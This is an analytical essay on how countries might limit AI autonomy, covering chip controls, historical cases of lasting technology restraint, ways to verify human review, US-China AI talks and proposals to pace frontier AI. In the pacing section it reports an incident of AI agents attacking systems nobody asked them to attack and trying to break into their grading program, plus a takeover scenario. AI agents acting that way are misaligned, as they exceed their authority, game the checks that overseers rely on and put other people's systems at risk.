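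The controls may have more effect on how many copies of a model China can run. A company trains a model once, but an economy that relies on AI workers needs chips for every one of them. A follower with an excellent model but few chips could run few AI workers, so Davidson's feedback between output and new workers would be weak there. Training has also depended on American hardware, which the Council of Economic Advisers says was used for almost all Chinese models.

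Washington does the opposite with its friends. The Council describes exports of American AI as a way to achieve global dominance. The European Union has promised to buy $40 billion of American AI chips as part of a trade agreement, and American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A restrictive European country therefore faces a leader that is eager to sell its technology, which helps the technology spread but creates a dependence that Washington could exploit. Washington could hold back the next shipment of chips unless the buyer loosened its AI rules, so the buyer may lose control of its own policy even if its income hasn't fallen far behind.

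Open-weight models reduce this risk, because nobody can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. If a country lost access to American services tomorrow, it could fall back on a model about three months older. The country would still need chips to run that model, and companies willing to give away new ones. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and seven of those came from China. Mozilla reports that the US government also considered banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it. The fallback depends on a small number of companies continuing to release their models, and on the American and Chinese governments continuing to allow it.

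### What can a country copy without delegating?

A country that restricts AI autonomy can still use some of what autonomous AI produces elsewhere. If unsupervised agents in a permissive country develop a drug, a battery or a way to forecast floods, the restrictive country can use it without letting any AI system act alone. It can also import goods from factories that run without people, and software that foreign agents wrote unattended. Its consumers benefit from the lower prices, although more of the income from production goes abroad.

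A restrictive country cannot copy the unsupervised work itself. If a permissive country's advantage is that its software settles insurance claims in seconds without staff, copying it would mean removing the staff, which the restrictive country's law forbids. Unlike the cuddly countries in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the restrictive country is then limited in what it can use as well as in what it can invent.

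Whether this produces a level gap or a growth gap depends on where growth comes from. Suppose a permissive economy makes 5 per cent more decisions each year, and each decision is worth 5 per cent more because of better drugs, designs and forecasts. Its output grows by a little over 10 per cent a year. A restrictive country copies all the improvements, but its fixed number of reviewers can't approve more decisions than before, so it grows at 5 per cent. If the two economies start at the same size, the permissive one is 3.4 times as large after 25 years, and the gap is still widening. If all the growth came from better decisions instead of more of them, the two countries would grow at the same rate.

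The numbers are invented, and the restrictive country is unusually strict. Most existing rules let people review a sample of decisions or only the disputed ones, so the number of reviewers doesn't limit the number of decisions. Requiring approval for a fixed list of grave decisions, such as prison sentences, wouldn't limit the rest of the economy either. A growth gap becomes likely when a law limits the total work AI may do to what the available people can approve. Copying can't close that gap, however quickly the models spread.

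## Which limits on useful technologies have lasted, and why?

Some countries have refused a useful technology for decades and stayed rich and independent, while others have dropped a limit within hours of being attacked. Comparing these cases gives some idea of which restrictions on AI autonomy could last.

### Looking for restraint

Two projects have collected examples. One of them, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because using it would have harmed others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, then studied the promising ones. By 2023 Jeffrey Heninger had finished three case studies: nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and human challenge trials, which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers.

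AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss from resisting nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, plus 1,000 to 10,000 lives. It puts the one-off loss from not running challenge trials of covid vaccines at $1 trillion to $10 trillion. But it isn't clear that anyone could have collected these sums, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt the cases. An earlier vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the world, but Pfizer might have earned little extra from it. A company that replaces its reviewers with AI saves their wages, so it has a more direct incentive.

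Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has listed about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he notes that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He thinks we underestimate restraint because people remember the weapons that exist much better than those that were never built. When a government drops a technology, people may also assume afterwards that it would never have worked.

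Sometimes they are right to assume so. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the electric cars' heavy, weak batteries must have mattered too. Both projects also looked for cases of restraint, so neither can show how often restraint succeeds.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

One of Maas's examples, which Dafoe also uses, is a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the story famous. In his account, Japan had some of the world's best-armed soldiers in the late sixteenth century, and its warriors then gradually went back to the sword.

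Historians doubt much of this. The shogunate controlled gunsmiths and limited who could own guns, but it never abolished guns, and it still required lords to bring a set number of them when called to military service. The historian David Howell found that villagers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from animals. Armies stopped buying new weapons mainly because the fighting had stopped. After the shogunate crushed a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for over two centuries.

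Japan therefore gave up very little while its isolation lasted. It missed two centuries of improvements in European weapons, but this did it no harm until American warships arrived in 1853. The isolation depended on Japan's distance from foreign powers and their little interest in it, which the shogunate did not control.

### Modified crops in Europe

Farmers in the European Union grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban such crops even after the EU has approved them as safe, and more than half have done so.

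In 2011 Julian Park and colleagues estimated that European farmers would earn €443 million to €929 million more a year if they could grow genetically modified crops wherever these were useful. Even the higher figure was only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the value of the EU's farm output. Most Europeans are rich enough not to notice the difference in food prices, and tariffs and subsidies protect many farmers from cheaper competitors abroad. Although the EU mostly refuses to grow modified crops, it imports around 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year to feed its livestock, much of it genetically modified.

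The United States, Canada and Argentina won a World Trade Organization case in 2006 against Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops, but European farmers still grow very few of them. European buyers have also influenced farming abroad. Monsanto shelved a modified wheat in 2004, partly because North American growers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

The EU is now loosening the limit for newer methods. In December 2025 its negotiators agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones, citing competitiveness as one reason.

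### Germany without nuclear power

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures after Fukushima cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of German output. Coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and imports replaced much of the rest. Most of the estimated cost came from deaths caused by the extra air pollution from coal.

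Germany could afford to phase out nuclear power, and no rival gained much from it. When Russia cut off most of its gas supply to Germany in 2022, the government kept the last reactors running only three and a half months longer than planned. Belgium faced the same energy crisis but extended the lives of two reactors and, in 2025, repealed its phase-out law.

### Two pilots in every airliner

Large airliners carry at least two pilots, even on long flights where the autopilot does most of the flying. The bank UBS estimated in 2018 that airlines could save about $15 billion a year, a little under 2 per cent of their revenue at the time, by flying with only one pilot.

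International standards require aircraft to fly with at least the minimum crew set when regulators certified them, which is two pilots for large airliners. Inspectors can check compliance by counting the people in the cockpit. Countries can refuse to accept aircraft and crews that fall below the standards, so an airline that unilaterally cut its crews to one pilot could lose its foreign routes.

Governments that want to relax the rule have therefore tried to change it for everyone. In 2022 more than 40 countries asked the UN's aviation agency to prepare for flights with one pilot. Europe's safety regulator studied a milder version, in which one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests. It concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this was as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. Crews have shrunk before, though. Many jets also carried a flight engineer before an American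 presidential task force accepted two-person crews for new airliners in 1981, over the objections of the main pilots' union.

### A limit that collapsed

The submarine rules of 1936 resembled a human approval rule more closely than any of these cases did. A protocol signed in London let submarines attack merchant ships, but in most cases only after getting the passengers and crew to safety. Nearly fifty states, including Germany, had accepted it when war broke out in 1939.

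A submarine that surfaced to follow the rules gave up concealment, its main advantage, and an aircraft or armed merchant ship could then sink it. Germany soon stopped following the rules. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Why some limits last

The table compares the five limits.

| Limit | Cost of keeping it | Threat from abroad | Hold over foreigners | Ease of checking | Who is harmed when others ignore it |
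|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Very small until 1853 | Weak until 1853 | None | Moderate | Japan, once foreigners came |
| Modified crops in Europe | At most about 0.25% of farm output | None | Large market | Easy, by testing seed | Mostly the growers' own countries, if anyone |
| Nuclear power in Germany | 0.1–0.3% of national output | Weak | None | Very easy | Mostly the country with the reactor, but also its neighbours |
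| Two pilots | Under 2% of airline revenue | None | Shared standard | Very easy | Mostly the airline's own passengers |
| Submarine rules | Loss of concealment in war | Severe | Shared treaty, no enforcement | Hard until after a sinking | Enemy and neutral sailors |

Every limit that lasted required little sacrifice, and no enemy was in a position to exploit it. These conditions seem to matter most, since Germany's limit lasted without a shared standard or any leverage over foreigners, while the submarine rules failed despite a treaty with nearly fifty members. But five hand-picked cases can only suggest this.

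Requiring a person to approve prison sentences or refusals of medical treatment probably costs about as little as the limits that lasted. Requiring human approval for AI decisions in general would cost more, because it would affect nearly every industry, while each of those limits affected only one. The cost would also rise as AI improved. By contrast, AI Impacts argues that nuclear power became easier to refuse because regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, which gave builders less practice and kept the technology expensive. A restrictive country can't slow AI's progress this way if permissive countries keep using and improving it.

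AI also pays off sooner than nuclear reactors did. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that strict nuclear rules won support partly because the economic benefits of reactors were hard to realise, whereas a company can train and sell an AI system within a year. Maas similarly notes that states have found it easier to drop technologies that offered no profit along the way.

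In civilian life, most countries face no threat from abroad that would push them to drop limits on a useful technology. Ukraine and Taiwan do, as does any army that expects to fight an opponent with faster weapons.

The EU can make a foreign bank offer human review to its European customers, much as it made foreign companies follow its privacy law, but it has far less influence over how foreign companies make the goods they sell. Testing an imported battery can't show whether a person approved each step of its design, the way testing a shipment of maize can show whether its genes were altered. Europe could therefore protect its citizens from automated decisions, but its manufacturers would still have to compete with factories that run without people.

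Aviation has a shared standard because aircraft from one country land in others. International banks and makers of medical devices already work under many common rules, so governments could plausibly agree on a standard for human review in those industries. Armies have much less reason to accept such a standard.

A failure in an automated benefits office harms only that country's claimants, but a failure in AI research might spread much further. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, a limit could fail even if nearly every country respected it.

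AI Impacts observes that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful, which can also make limits last. This should help rules that require human approval survive even after they stop being worthwhile. But norms can weaken quickly if they depend on a few people. Climate scientists long treated geoengineering research as taboo. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

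### Did a person really decide?

A rule requiring human approval is harder to check than a rule on how many pilots must be in a cockpit. Inspectors can count pilots, but a signature looks the same whether the official spent ten minutes or one second on the case.

A low override rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and careful reviewers notice 45 per cent of those errors, they will correct only 0.9 per cent of decisions. The Polish job-centre clerks who changed fewer than one result in a hundred may have been clicking "approve" without looking, or the software may have been quite accurate.

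A better test is to plant errors. Airport security managers already project false images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether the staff notice. A regulator could similarly slip ten decisions it knows to be wrong into an official's queue, and catch them before they take effect. A reviewer who usually notices 45 per cent of errors would miss all ten only about once in 400 tries:

$$(1-0.45)^{10}\approx 0.0025$$

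An official who approves all ten is therefore almost certainly not reviewing properly. At ten minutes a case, the test takes less than two hours. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the official will learn to spot the test.

A regulator could also have a second team decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. If the official agrees with the AI far more often than the second team does, especially where the AI was wrong, the official is probably deferring to it. Records of how long each review took are useful too, though an official can leave a case open without working on it.

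An office's procedures can also discourage officials from disagreeing. If each correction requires a written explanation and a manager's consent, while each approval takes one click, most officials will approve. Regulators can check for this by reading the procedures.

All of these tests cost little compared with the reviews. But they need access to the office's systems and staff, which a government has at home but almost never in a rival's country. No army will let foreign inspectors plant false targets in its command system. Verification is therefore a manageable problem for a domestic approval rule but a serious one for a treaty.

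### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed mostly on principles that required them to give up little. In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping said that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made the same commitment for their own weapons in 2022. The Lima statement had no way to check compliance, but neither side had much reason to cheat. A machine that can start a nuclear war by mistake endangers its owner as much as anyone else, and leaders presumably want to decide for themselves whether to launch.

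The two governments went somewhat further in 2026. They held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported in September. When Xi visited Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on communications in a military crisis. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents with its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

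On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

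Taken literally, the agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons. It could rule out a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, which neither navy is likely to give up, or it could require only that an officer switch the gun on. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Yet the day after Bessent spoke, American opposition helped keep the UN conference from agreeing to a binding treaty. The US government apparently finds a vague promise to one rival easier to accept than a definition that lawyers could apply.

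### The proposals to pace AI

Amodei wants restraint in AI research itself, where the gains from delegation may be largest. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that AI had begun to improve much faster because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei also worried about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

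Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

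In November Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

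Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These are real limits on AI autonomy, although they restrict when a model may do a kind of work rather than requiring a person to approve each step. The voluntary wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require, which suggests how far a company thinks it can restrain itself while its competitors remain free to continue.

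The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signatories called it "morally binding" and left room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

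The accord gives companies more ways to notice a problem but does not require any of them to slow down. A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law. That risk might hold companies to their promises while they are easy to keep, but it is unlikely to do so if keeping one would mean losing the lead.

### Would pacing protect the leaders?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors.

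The criticism is more persuasive for some of the rules than for others. A $5 million audit is trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up, unless the law applies only to companies with the strongest models. A waiting period mostly restrains the leading companies, because they have much stronger models to put to work. But if they all have to wait, their ranking is also less likely to change, which benefits whoever is ahead. An agreement among competitors to slow down is close to what competition law forbids, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

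Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, Parekh reports. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much. They may have expected it to hold back competitors or thought a 14-day wait too short to matter, but one morning's share price isn't enough to tell which.

A commercial motive also doesn't make a rule bad. The pilots' union had a financial interest in larger crews, but a second pilot does catch mistakes. Amodei's opponents have commercial interests too. Parekh writes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Nvidia earns more if it can sell chips to more countries.

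### Would it hand China the lead?

A rough calculation shows why critics worry about China. Suppose an American company needs six months to build each new generation of models, and a mandatory wait delays each one by a further 75 days. A Chinese competitor starts 93 days behind, the lag Raschka measured for the best open-weight model, and builds at the same pace without the wait. It would still be 18 days behind at the next generation, but about two months ahead at the one after.

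That almost certainly overstates the danger. The American company could keep working during the wait with its staff and older models. Its unreleased models may be further ahead than the public ones, and American export controls limit how many advanced chips the Chinese company can buy. A follower that learns partly by copying would also slow down when the leader did. Still, a lead of a few months leaves little room for repeated waits of two or three months each, so the critics are right that a country pacing itself alone could lose much of its lead.

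Amodei proposes keeping the export controls while seeking an agreement with China. The two aims are hard to combine. BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen summit. If the United States offers a joint slowdown while withholding chips, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect it of trying to preserve its lead.

China has reasons to agree. A runaway AI system would threaten it too, and because it is behind, it would gain time to catch up if the United States slowed down. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Checking that both sides comply is the harder problem. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pace AI, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But it is hard to imagine China admitting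 American evaluators to its leading laboratories, or OpenAI admitting Chinese ones. Inspecting buildings from outside wouldn't be enough, because a data centre training an AI model may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine, as AI Impacts notes.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests a more modest next step, in which China and the United States would discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Compliance would be easier to check than the pace of research, because anyone can test a public model for the promised safeguards.

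The Soviet Union and the United States agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and that August signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. If the United States and China follow that pattern, they will probably agree first on incident warnings and on safeguards in released models. Limits on how much AI research runs without people would come much later, because neither government can yet check that from outside.
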